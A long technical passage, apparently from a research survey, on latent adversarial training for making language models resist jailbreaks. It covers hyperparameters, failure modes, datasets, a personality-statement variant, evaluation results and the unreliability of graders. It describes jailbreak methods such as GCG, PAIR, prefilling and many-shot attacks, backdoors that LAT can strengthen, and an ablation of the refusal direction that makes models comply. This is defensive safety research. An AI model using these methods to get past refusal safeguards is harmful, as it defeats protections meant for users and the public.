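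Two replications from 2026 give more complete recipes. One is from Assogba and colleagues. The other is from Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. Its settings belong to a variant of LAT that trains on 66 statements about personality instead of harmful requests, without any benign loss. The two recipes agree on nearly everything:

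| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Perturbed activations | Embeddings and the residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24 (the personality variant adds layer 30) |
| Bound ε (L2 length) | 6 |
| PGD iterations per step | 16 |
| Weight updates per step | 4 |
| Trained weights | LoRA adapters of rank 64 on the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block and the up and down matrices of the feed-forward block |

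LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For each chosen weight matrix W, it learns a correction BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. Together they have 524,288 entries, about 3% of W's 16.8 million. Training only B and A saves memory. LoRA also suits the KL penalty, because the program can get the original model's probabilities by switching off the correction instead of loading a second copy of the model.

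The 16 PGD iterations and four weight updates take 20 forward and backward passes on the harmful batch, or five per update. Running a new 16-iteration search before every update would take 17 passes per update.

Assogba and colleagues also give learning rates of 0.001 for PGD and 0.00008 for the weights, with the AdamW optimiser. The PGD rate can make ε irrelevant. Some versions of PGD move each number in δ by roughly the learning rate in each iteration. After 16 iterations, each number could have moved by at most about 0.016, and a vector of 4,096 such numbers by at most about 0.016 × √4,096 ≈ 1.0. If δ started at zero, it would never come near a bound of 6. If it started at a random point on the bound, PGD would hardly change its direction. Anyone who copies these values can check for this by recording the length of δ before and after the search.

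The bound is also easy to misread. The attack in the original paper limits the L2 length of δ separately at each layer, but the formula leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each token's vector or to all the prompt's vectors together. With a bound of 6 per token, the perturbation of a 20-token prompt could have a total length of nearly 27. A value of ε taken from one program could therefore be several times too large or too small in another.

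Of these researchers, only Merzouk and colleagues report separate tests of layer and ε, which they ran on Qwen3-8B. When they perturbed one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 reduced the attack success rate most, and the embeddings and final layers had much less effect. Perturbing all five places at once lowered the attack success rate to a given level in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer. Part of this advantage may arise because five separate bounds of 6 allow a larger total perturbation than one.

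The attack success rate kept falling as ε increased, but only slowly beyond ε = 1. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the exact value matters little in the useful range. Their evidence covers robustness for their variant, but they do not report how utility changed with ε. A larger bound could still do more damage to ordinary behaviour even where it makes the model no more robust.

For untargeted LAT, Casper and colleagues swept across layers and got the best results fairly early in the network, at layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. These layers differ from the ones chosen for targeted LAT, which is a reason to repeat the sweep for a new task, though the results don't necessarily contradict each other because the tasks and adversaries also differed.

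An L2 bound treats all directions in activation space alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance that accounts for this and found no clear difference. In an unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the activations so that they varied equally along the main directions, applied the bound in the rescaled space, and converted δ back. They describe the result as weaker unlearning with a smaller loss of general ability, but the LAT model's MMLU accuracy was almost the same with the rescaling (44.0%) as without it (43.9%). They also switched to low-rank adapters at the same time, so the comparison is hard to interpret. A plain L2 bound looks like a sensible default.

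The number of steps depends on the data and on when utility starts to fall. Assogba and colleagues trained for 500 steps. Merzouk and colleagues stopped their personality variant after 30 steps on Qwen3-8B because the model became less capable beyond that point. With standard targeted LAT, the same model needed 100 steps to bring the success rate of plain harmful requests down to about 5%. They stopped standard LAT when utility began to fall, and note that this made it less robust than in the original paper.

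### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

The untargeted adversary that Casper and colleagues used needs no harmful completion. The search and the weight update use the same loss, in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; -\log P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)$$

This makes no difference in the two-number example, because the model can only refuse or comply, so pushing it away from refusal also pushes it toward compliance. A real model can fail to refuse in many other ways, such as writing nonsense.

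Suppose one perturbation leaves the model with a 20% chance of refusing, 5% of complying and 75% of producing nonsense. A second leaves it with a 40% chance of refusing, 55% of complying and 5% of producing nonsense. The untargeted adversary maximizes the loss on the refusal, so it selects the first perturbation, where that loss is 1.61 rather than 0.92. The targeted adversary minimizes its attack loss, so it selects the second, where that loss is 1.11 rather than 3.22.

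This choice affects what the model learns from the weight update. The away term is only 0.05 under the first perturbation, because the model is unlikely to comply anyway, and 0.80 under the second. With an untargeted adversary, much of the training could therefore go into teaching the model to refuse instead of producing nonsense, and the model would get little practice at resisting a state in which it is about to comply.

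Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama 3 8B. Untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT did, though more than plain refusal training. But even targeted LAT did little harm, with MMLU accuracy of 61.3% compared with 63.9% after refusal training. Untargeted LAT was about as robust as targeted LAT or slightly less so against most attacks, but much less robust against GCG and prefilling. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue from there.

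A likely reason is that these two attacks resemble the targeted adversary. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes a compliant opening likely, and prefilling supplies that opening directly. Training a model against perturbations that raise the probability of a harmful answer would prepare it for both. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.

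For jailbreaks, targeted LAT is the better choice if harmful completions are available, because GCG and prefilling are among the first attacks that someone with an open model would try. The untargeted version is more attractive when the developer can't describe the bad behaviour well enough to write examples of it.

### How training goes wrong

The most abrupt failure occurs when the loss becomes NaN ("not a number"). A single update with that loss makes the weights NaN too, which leaves the model unusable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that handling NaNs and interleaving ordinary fine-tuning were both key to stable training, but they do not say where the NaNs came from.

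The away term is a plausible source of infinite losses, because it contains log(1 − p) and the targeted adversary pushes p toward 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, a probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, which makes the loss infinite. The obvious precautions are to compute the term in 32-bit precision, limit p to slightly below 1, and skip any batch whose loss or gradient isn't finite. Occasional skipped batches are harmless, but if they become more frequent, the adversary is probably too strong for the current settings.

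Badly chosen layers and bounds are harder to notice because the run finishes normally. Casper and colleagues report that LAT was less predictable than training on perturbed inputs and needed more configuration to get strong results. They add that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. For example, each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors often get longer with depth. A δ of length 6 is half as long as a vector of length 12, but only a tenth as long as a vector of length 60.

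If ε is too small, the attack hardly changes the model's output and the weight updates amount to ordinary refusal training. One way to spot this is to compare PGD with random noise, which Casper and colleagues used as a control. Noise has little effect on the loss in so many dimensions, so if PGD's δ raises the loss no more than noise of the same length does, PGD isn't finding an effective attack.

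If ε is too large, the model may have no good way to resist the perturbation. In the two-number example, P(refuse) falls to 0.5 at ε = 0.67 and to 0.32 at ε = 1. A strong enough perturbation could remove every sign of what the prompt asked for, and the model could then refuse reliably only by refusing every prompt. The defence loss might stay high, or it might fall while the benign loss rises, so it helps to record the two separately.

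Settings that suit one model can also fail on another. Assogba and colleagues report a single LAT recipe for four models. Their combined utility score, an average of MMLU, instruction-following and fluency, fell by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5 7B and by 48.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed layer numbers may contribute to such differences, because layer 24 is close to the output of Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, but only a little past the middle of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. The benign loss may also matter. Their printed objective doesn't include one, although they say they followed the original procedure.

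Sheshadri and colleagues tried adding LAT to R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, and found the training unstable. They did not explain the instability and left the combination for future work.

In unlearning, an adversary that is too strong can stop the method from working at all. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model to produce a fixed random vector at one layer when it reads dangerous text. LAT helped most when the adversary acted on the layer just before that one. When they moved the adversary one layer further back, they had to use a smaller ε or the model did not unlearn. The perturbation probably did more damage from there because it passed through an extra layer before reaching the one where RMU measures its loss. When unlearning fails this way, the forget loss stays high and test scores on the forbidden subject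 barely drop.

A training run can make a model worse in ways the developer isn't measuring, even when the losses look normal. Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 2 7B and then trained it on clean data. With some configurations and stopping times, LAT strengthened a backdoor, as did embedding-space adversarial training and random perturbations. This doesn't show up in the training loss, because the trigger never appears in the training data.

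## Assembling the data, and why so much is used

Each loss in the training loop uses only its own dataset, so the harmful prompts and their completions determine which behaviour LAT changes, and the benign prompts determine which behaviour it protects.

Sheshadri and colleagues kept this division in all their experiments, although the kind of data changed with the task:

| Task | Data with perturbations | Data without perturbations |
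| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer | UltraChat, a large collection of machine-written conversations |
| Removing backdoors | The "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected answers | The "helpful" part of HH-RLHF |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | The original text and a version with generic names and details | UltraChat |
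| Forgetting dangerous biology and cybersecurity | Technical documents on those subjects | WikiText, plus Alpaca instructions in one of two methods |

The paper's main text lists UltraChat for the Harry Potter runs, but its appendix lists WikiText and Alpaca. Anyone repeating the runs should check the published code.

Sheshadri and colleagues' paper does not give the size of the jailbreak datasets. Merzouk and colleagues put them at 4,947 harmful and 165,297 benign prompts, or about 33 benign prompts for each harmful one. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAT, one of the two embedding-space methods, uses about 500 harmful and 200,000 benign examples, or about 400 benign examples for each harmful one. CAPO, the other, needs no utility data.

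### Building the harmful set

Sheshadri and colleagues used other language models to write their harmful dataset. They followed Self-Instruct, a method in which a model is given a few examples and produces more like them. The examples came from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests released with the GCG attack, and Mistral 7B produced the new ones. The researchers kept requests of intermediate length, turned each into a vector with BERT and grouped similar vectors into clusters. They took one request from each cluster, so the number of clusters set the size of the dataset. Two requests for the same bomb recipe in different words would probably land in the same cluster, and only one would be kept.

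Each request then needed two answers, one compliant and one refusing. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had trained to be helpful, generated the compliant answers. Llama 2 7B, instructed to refuse, generated the refusals.

This takes little effort, but it has side effects. A Llama 3 model trained on these pairs learns to refuse in Llama 2's words, and its away term lowers the probability of Zephyr's wording, which may differ from what Llama 3 would write if it complied. It would be worse if Zephyr had refused in an answer labelled "compliant", because the adversary would then push toward a refusal and the away term would train the model against refusing. The paper describes filters for the prompts but none for the completions, so it seems worth running a harmfulness classifier over both columns of completions before training.

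The AdvBench account of where these prompts came from is almost certainly right for the original models, though Merzouk and colleagues write that LAT trains on harmful requests from HarmBench. HarmBench is far too small for that. The test set that *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) used has 159 harmful prompts. LAT's harmful prompts also exist as a separate dataset. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.datasets.llm_latent_adversarial_training_harmful_dataset*, part of a toolkit for testing language models, downloads it from a repository under the name LLM-LAT, which Sheshadri and colleagues also used to release their models. The two sources may have been confused because HarmBench was one source of graders and is the usual source of test prompts.

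If LAT had used HarmBench prompts for training, a low attack success rate on HarmBench could be partly because the model had already seen the questions. Since the seeds came from AdvBench, most of the test prompts should be new to the model, though the topics still overlap (both lists cover things like weapons and hacking).

### Why the need for data might grow

In targeted LAT, each perturbation pushes the model toward one harmful answer to one prompt. A model that learns to resist perturbations on a request about explosives may not resist them on a request about fraud. If it doesn't, the harmful set has to include every type of harm the developer cares about, with enough variety that the model can't just memorise the requests. Repeating a prompt adds some variety, because each new search produces a new perturbation δ, but it can't add a missing topic.

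If Casper and colleagues are right that many failures share a smaller number of internal states, a modest number of prompts could reach most of those states.

Ordinary behaviour is much broader than harmful behaviour, which may be why the benign examples far outnumber the harmful ones. The benign loss constrains the model only on the kind of text it covers. A KL penalty on everyday conversation, for example, could stay near zero while the model gets worse at multi-step arithmetic, if the arithmetic depends on weights that the conversations barely use. Neither dataset teaches the model much about harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, because the harmful set contains requests that deserve a refusal and the benign set consists mostly of requests that nobody would refuse.

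There is also a theoretical reason to expect robust training to need more data than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved it for a simple classification problem. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

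The learner doesn't know the vector θ\*, which has length √d, and has to estimate it from examples. If the noise σ is no more than a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough to reach 99% accuracy with high probability. Now suppose an adversary may change every number in a test input by up to ε. With noise at the upper end of that range, any learning algorithm then needs at least on the order of

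$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples to do much better than guessing.

To see where the extra need comes from, suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every entry of θ\* is 1 or −1. The learner uses one positive example as its estimate w and classifies a new input by the sign of w · x. Each entry of w is 1 or −1 plus noise several times larger, so w is a poor estimate of θ\*. It still classifies well because the noise mostly cancels out over 10,000 entries. The score for a new positive input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is negative for only about one in 20,000 such inputs.

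The adversary keeps the noise from cancelling by moving every entry of x by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the score. The total drop is 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values in w, or about 10,200, which leaves the classifier no better than chance. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in w halves, the adversary can lower the score by only about 5,400, and the error rate under attack is about 0.03%. A learner that knew θ\* exactly would withstand the attack easily, so the first classifier failed because one example wasn't enough to estimate θ\* accurately.

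A factor of four is small, but it grows with the square root of the dimension, so multiplying the dimension by 100 would multiply the extra data needed by about ten.

This theorem makes it plausible that LAT needs more data, but it doesn't give a figure for language models. It limits the change to each number in the input separately, whereas LAT usually bounds the total length of δ. The theorem's learner also starts from nothing, while a chat model has already learned from its earlier training to tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. The result also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues show that for a similar problem with binary inputs, a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra data entirely.

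### How much of the data a run reads

The counts of 165,297 and 200,000 are the numbers of prompts available to the training program. A run may read only some of them, and may need even fewer.

In their backdoor runs, Sheshadri and colleagues trained for 1,024 steps on batches of 16, or 16,384 examples counting repeats. Their Harry Potter runs used 100 batches of 16, or 1,600 pieces of text, with four steps on each batch. They don't report the number of steps or the batch size for the jailbreak runs.

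Assogba and colleagues' LAT recipe ran for 500 steps. At 16 benign prompts per step, it would use 8,000 prompts, less than 5% of the benign set. At the same batch size, it would go through the harmful set about 1.6 times. The batch size is a guess for the jailbreak experiments, but it would have to be about 330 for a 500-step run to use all the benign data.

The number of benign prompts probably reflects what data was readily available. UltraChat is free to download, and a widely used cleaned-up version is called UltraChat200k, which would explain the round 200,000 for CAT. A developer has little reason to cut such a dataset down before training, because unused prompts only take up disk space.

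No published experiment appears to have measured how much data LAT needs, as distinct from how much is used. Measuring this would require training the same model with, for example, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 distinct harmful prompts while keeping the number of steps, the adversary and the benign data fixed, then varying the size of the benign set in the same way. Comparing LAT with CAT can't replace this experiment, because the two also differ in where the adversary acts and in their losses.

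Some indirect evidence suggests that much smaller datasets can work. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* describes a different safety method, which trains a model to emit a special token when its answer turns harmful. It used 5,000 benign prompts from Alpaca. For the harmful data, it sampled 32 harmful continuations for each prompt in the HarmBench training set, which gets more variety from a short list. But that method doesn't train against a latent adversary, so the numbers may not carry over.

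### Training on personality statements

Latent personality alignment (LPA), a variant of LAT, is the most direct challenge to the idea that LAT needs a lot of data, because it trains on only 66 short statements. Two 2026 papers describe it, one by Le and colleagues (May) and one by Merzouk and colleagues (July). Merzouk co-wrote both, so the second isn't an independent replication.

A system prompt presents the task as a personality self-assessment. The model then reads a statement such as "I hold a grudge" and should answer "I do not agree with this statement." The adversary looks for a perturbation that makes the model agree, and the weight update trains the model to keep disagreeing. None of the statements mentions a harmful request. The researchers hypothesise that a model represents traits like malice and carelessness in much the same way as readiness to do harm, so stabilising one also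 stabilises the other.

The two papers use different sets of 66 statements. In Le and colleagues' set, the model should agree with 45 positive statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and reject 21 that describe sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. Merzouk and colleagues use only negative statements in their main version.

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in percent. AutoPrompt is an older token search related to GCG, and TAP is a method related to PAIR that explores several rewrites of a request at once. The Llama results come from Le and colleagues, and the Mistral results come from Merzouk and colleagues.

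| Model | Training | Direct request | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 17 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| | LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| | CAT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 19 |
| | LPA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| | LPA-overfit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3 | 40 | 7 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| | LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
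| | CAT | 9 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 37 | 34 |
| | LPA | 3 | 34 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| | LPA-overfit | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 79 | 78 | 81 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| | LPA | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 17 |

LPA and LPA-overfit come from the same grid search over settings. For LPA, Le and colleagues picked the most robust model that lost at most 2% on MMLU, and for LPA-overfit they allowed a loss of up to 15%. The chosen models had trained for only 11 to 18 steps.

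On Llama 3, LPA did impressively well for a method that trains on only 66 sentences about personality. It matched LAT on nearly every jailbreak and was behind only on plain requests. On Llama 2, however, standard LPA had little effect. GCG still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 40% before training, and TAP's success rate fell by one point. Le and colleagues call this competitive robustness, which overstates the result, since LAT stopped nearly every attack on the same model. Even with LPA-overfit, GCG succeeded 16% of the time.

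Merzouk and colleagues report success rates near zero on Qwen3-8B for plain requests and all five jailbreak methods. Mistral is a useful addition because it had little safety training to begin with. After eight steps, with settings carried over from Qwen, its six success rates fell by 82% on average. The token attacks and AutoDAN almost stopped working, but a third of plain requests still succeeded. It is odd that plain requests worked so much better than optimised attacks. The trained model may reject the optimised prompts because they contain strange text, though neither paper tests this.

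Le and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on six other sets of harmful prompts, where LPA reduced the average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6%. They conclude that training on personality generalises better than training on specific harmful behaviour, but the experiment can't support that conclusion because it compares LPA only with the original model, not with a LAT model.

### Do the statements matter?

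To test whether the personality theory mattered or any 66 sentences would do, Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits and reject the good ones. TAP then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% on the original model and 6% with the normal answers. They report that most attacks succeeded more often on the reversed model than on the original, although for AutoDAN and AutoPrompt the difference was only one or two points.

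Merzouk and colleagues tested a wider set of variations on Qwen3-8B. They reversed the answers, shuffled them at random, used traits with no obvious link to safety (such as artistic interests and sociability), and trained on all 3,767 statements in the question bank. Each variant could eventually make plain harmful requests rarely succeed, but doing so severely damaged the model's general ability. At a success rate of 5%, the version with only negative statements kept at least 19% more of its score on a shortened MMLU than any other.

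The content of the statements clearly affects what the model loses. But latent adversarial training on shuffled or irrelevant statements also lowered the attack success rate, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything about harm. A sufficiently damaged model would also fail to give useful instructions for building a bomb. The finding also seems to conflict with the earlier paper, where reversed answers made Llama 3 less robust. The two experiments used different models and statements, and possibly different numbers of steps, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

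Using the full question bank, which has 57 times as many statements, gave a worse result. This is the closest thing here to an experiment on data size, but the larger set also added many unrelated traits, so it is stronger evidence that the data should be relevant than that less of it is needed.

Variants that mixed positive and negative statements reached similar robustness but lost more general ability. Merzouk and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that disagreeing with a bad trait suppresses one fairly narrow direction in the activations, while agreeing with a good one constrains many. A simpler possibility is that when every statement is negative, the correct answer is always the same sentence, so the model can learn to disagree regardless of the statement. Merzouk and colleagues considered a version of this worry and checked whether LPA had simply made the model refuse more.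 It had, but by much less than LAT. Training a model to disagree with 66 neutral statements would be a more direct check.

The only refusal in the training data is a line in the system prompt that lets the model decline to answer. With that line removed, plain requests succeeded 4% of the time, close to the rate for the full method, so LPA doesn't seem to depend on it.

All of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Merzouk and colleagues tuned the settings only on Qwen3-8B. GCG and AutoPrompt had access to the trained model's weights, but nobody designed an attack specifically against LPA, such as one that exploits the self-assessment framing. Language models judged many of the answers, and they can misjudge adversarial text.

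### How large the saving is

Merzouk and colleagues say that LPA uses about 75 times fewer examples than LAT. That figure covers only harmful prompts, since LAT's 4,947 divided by LPA's 66 is 75. With benign prompts included, LAT has 170,244 examples and the ratio is about 2,600. Le and colleagues count both kinds, using slightly rounded numbers, and arrive at "over 1000×".

Both ratios compare the amount of data supplied. The difference in training time is smaller, with Le and colleagues reporting 45 to 90 minutes for LAT and 5 to 10 minutes for LPA, or about nine times less. That gap makes sense if a LAT run never reads most of its benign prompts. CAT took 5 to 11 hours, so LPA saves more time over CAT than over LAT.

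LPA probably works without benign data partly because it runs for only 11 or 30 steps, which gives the weights little time to drift. A longer run would presumably need some way to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

For someone training an English-language chat model, the saving in effort is small, because LAT's harmful prompts and UltraChat are both public. It could be worth much more in a language or field without such datasets, or where developers would rather not write thousands of dangerous answers. They would still need some harmful prompts to choose between models. Le and colleagues didn't use harmful requests to update the weights, but they did use them to select their final models by attack success rate.

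## Testing the trained model against jailbreaks

Attackers control only the text given to a deployed model, so a developer has to test a LAT model with adversarial prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for two Meta chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

### Six attacks on two Llama models

Sheshadri and colleagues used six attacks. Five were plain harmful requests, PAIR, GCG, AutoPrompt and prefilling. The sixth combined GCG with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, so that the model continues the pattern. They judged the answers with a version of StrongREJECT that runs on GPT-4o.

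The experiment on Llama 3 compared plain refusal training with the full method, which adds adversaries at the embeddings and in the residual stream. Each method produced three models, trained with different random seeds. The table gives the average attack success rates in percent, with standard errors across the three runs.

| Attack | Original Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
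| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 2.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 |

LAT had the lowest attack success rate on every attack where there was room to improve. Except on PAIR, refusal training alone accounts for most of the reduction, including 84% of the drop from the original model to the LAT model on both prefilling and GCG. PAIR succeeded more often after refusal training than before. The difference between refusal training and LAT is also clearest on PAIR, at 11 percentage points. For prefilling and GCG, the differences are about two and a half times their standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence from three runs per method.

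This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residual-stream adversaries, because no Llama 3 model was trained with the embedding adversary alone. The Llama 2 experiment did include such a model, as well as one trained on GCG suffixes with R2D2. The average success rate across the six attacks was 15.2% for the original Llama 2, 2.9% with R2D2 and 1.7% with embedding perturbations. Adding LAT to the embedding perturbations gave the best average robustness, but it could lower the success rate by at most the remaining 1.7 points.

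The Llama 2 results are therefore good evidence that training on perturbed vectors can match training on token attacks. They are much weaker evidence that perturbing hidden activations works better than perturbing embeddings, because training with perturbed embeddings already left little room for improvement.

### How much the grader matters

Large tests produce too many answers to read by hand, so researchers use a language model to judge which attacks succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their analysis with the HarmBench grader, and the success rates changed greatly. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the StrongREJECT figure first and the HarmBench figure second.

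| Model | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 3 8B | 8.9 / 54.0 | 48.8 / 72.9 | 19.7 / 59.6 | 16.5 / 32.3 |
| Original Llama 2 7B | 17.7 / 39.0 | 27.7 / 59.4 | 16.8 / 41.7 | 20.8 / 94.9 |
| Llama 2 7B with R2D2 | 6.5 / 18.0 | 7.3 / 21.5 | 0.7 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 11.1 |
| Llama 2 7B with embedding perturbations | 3.0 / 17.7 | 4.3 / 14.6 | 1.9 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

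On the original Llama 3, PAIR's success rate was six times as high with the HarmBench grader as with StrongREJECT, while prefilling's was only 1.5 times as high. Because this ratio isn't constant, the choice of grader could affect comparisons between models.

Some comparisons therefore depend on the grader. With StrongREJECT, the original Llama 3 looks harder to jailbreak with PAIR than the original Llama 2, but with HarmBench it looks easier. With StrongREJECT, embedding perturbations appear to halve PAIR's success relative to R2D2, but with HarmBench the two methods are almost equal. Sheshadri and colleagues say the overall trends are similar under both graders. That seems right for the large differences between trained and untrained models, but not for differences of a few points between training methods.

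Attack success rates from different papers can't be compared unless the papers used the same grader. For example, a LAT model with a 5% attack success rate under HarmBench's grader could be more robust than another with a 3% rate under StrongREJECT's.

Even success rates measured with StrongREJECT may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the answers and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it labelled successful were false positives.

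False positives from the grader matter most for models with the lowest attack success rates. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 3% of refusals as successful attacks. A model that refuses every request would then have a reported success rate of 3%, close to LAT's 3.3% against PAIR. For a model that complies half the time, the same grader would raise the rate only from 50% to 51.5%, provided it caught every real success. The standard errors don't account for grading mistakes, because they measure variation between training runs and all the runs used the same grader.

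In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on how often graders make such mistakes. They attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench prompts and five methods, including GCG and PAIR. A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT graded the answers, and people then checked 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They labelled only 1,437 of these, or 22%, as harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The labellers counted an answer as harmful if it at least partly complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work in practice.

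The 22% can't simply be applied to the LAT results, because none of the four models had LAT training and the grader was a different version of StrongREJECT. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, also makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the text. If a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, 10,000 refusals would yield about ten apparent successes, so the attack could be counted as successful without ever getting a harmful answer.

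Schwinn and colleagues also ran four other graders, including HarmBench's, on a balanced selection of the human-labelled answers. They report that these graders did only slightly better than chance on average. But StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the selection, so the harmless ones were all answers it had misjudged. The other graders would probably do better on a normal mixture of answers, most of which are plain refusals. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it hadn't flagged.

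The researchers expect graders to be less reliable when a model writes in an unfamiliar style. This is a particular concern for LAT because a model trained under strong perturbations could produce odd or incoherent answers, unlike the text used to validate the grader.

One suggested correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. For example, if a grader flags 20 answers out of 200 and a person confirms 12 of them, the rate falls from 10% to 6%. For a LAT model, a person can often read every flagged answer, because a success rate of 3.3% on 200 requests produces only about seven. It also helps to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the correction doesn't account for harmful answers the grader missed.

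### Why the attacks should fit the model

Sheshadri and colleagues found it relatively difficult to jailbreak their LAT-trained Llama 3 by hand, but some of their prompts worked. So the model still had failures, despite the low success rates of the six attacks in their tests.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues tested LAT and three other defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B, on 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Experienced testers could talk to the model over several turns, and each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. They could not access the model's internals or prefill its answers. Other people and a GPT-4o grader checked the apparent successes, which should have removed many false positives.

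The testers succeeded on 75.4% of the behaviours with the LAT model, while the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 5.8%. Together, the six attacks succeeded on 10.0%, counting a behaviour as broken if any of them worked. They included PAIR, GCG and AutoPrompt, which Sheshadri and colleagues had also used.

Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing these rates because the automated attacks had a single turn, while up to three people could work on a behaviour and change their approach after each answer. The experiment also doesn't show how much LAT helped against people, since all four models had some defence. Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four, so LAT may have slowed the testers down. But the average leaves out failed attempts, and the other averages ranged from 12.6 to 16.5 minutes.

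How the defences compared also depended on whether the attacks were automated or human. The six automated attacks combined had a success rate of 8.3% against RR, another defence that changes the model's internal representations, and a similar 10.0% against LAT. Human testers, however, succeeded on 51.7% of behaviours with RR, far fewer than with LAT.

Automated attacks can miss failures because researchers usually choose the attack settings before they see the trained model. GCG, for instance, usually aims for a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is", which LAT's away term may have made unlikely. GCG could then fail even though the model would still comply in different words. To fit the attack to the model, researchers would first find out how that model phrases its answers when it complies, then use that wording as the target.

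A suffix copied from an attack on the original model is an even weaker test. The search optimised it for weights that LAT has since changed, so it may fail even if the trained model is no harder to attack. Testers should rerun the search on the trained weights.

Rerunning GCG isn't always enough, because training can make a model's gradients a poor guide to successful prompts. If a longer search or more random starts raise the success rate noticeably, the original test was too weak. If an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as PAIR, works much better than GCG, the gradients may be misleading. Reporting the share of requests that at least one attack broke, as Li and colleagues did, also helps, because a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work.

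### What LAT does to the representation of refusal

Attackers with access to the weights can attack a model without a jailbreak prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and that removing this direction makes the models comply with harmful requests. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used this attack in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* to study how LAT changes a model internally.

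They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations and one trained with LAT at layer 4. The LAT version was trained using Casper and colleagues' code and an untargeted adversary, so it differs from the model that resisted jailbreaks in the experiments above.

To find the refusal direction, they ran each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token position in layer 14. The difference between the two averages gives a refusal vector, and dividing by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The attack then changes every activation x, at all layers and token positions, to

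$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

This removes the part of x that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), the part along r̂ has length 2.6, and subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08). The model then can't use that direction to represent anything.

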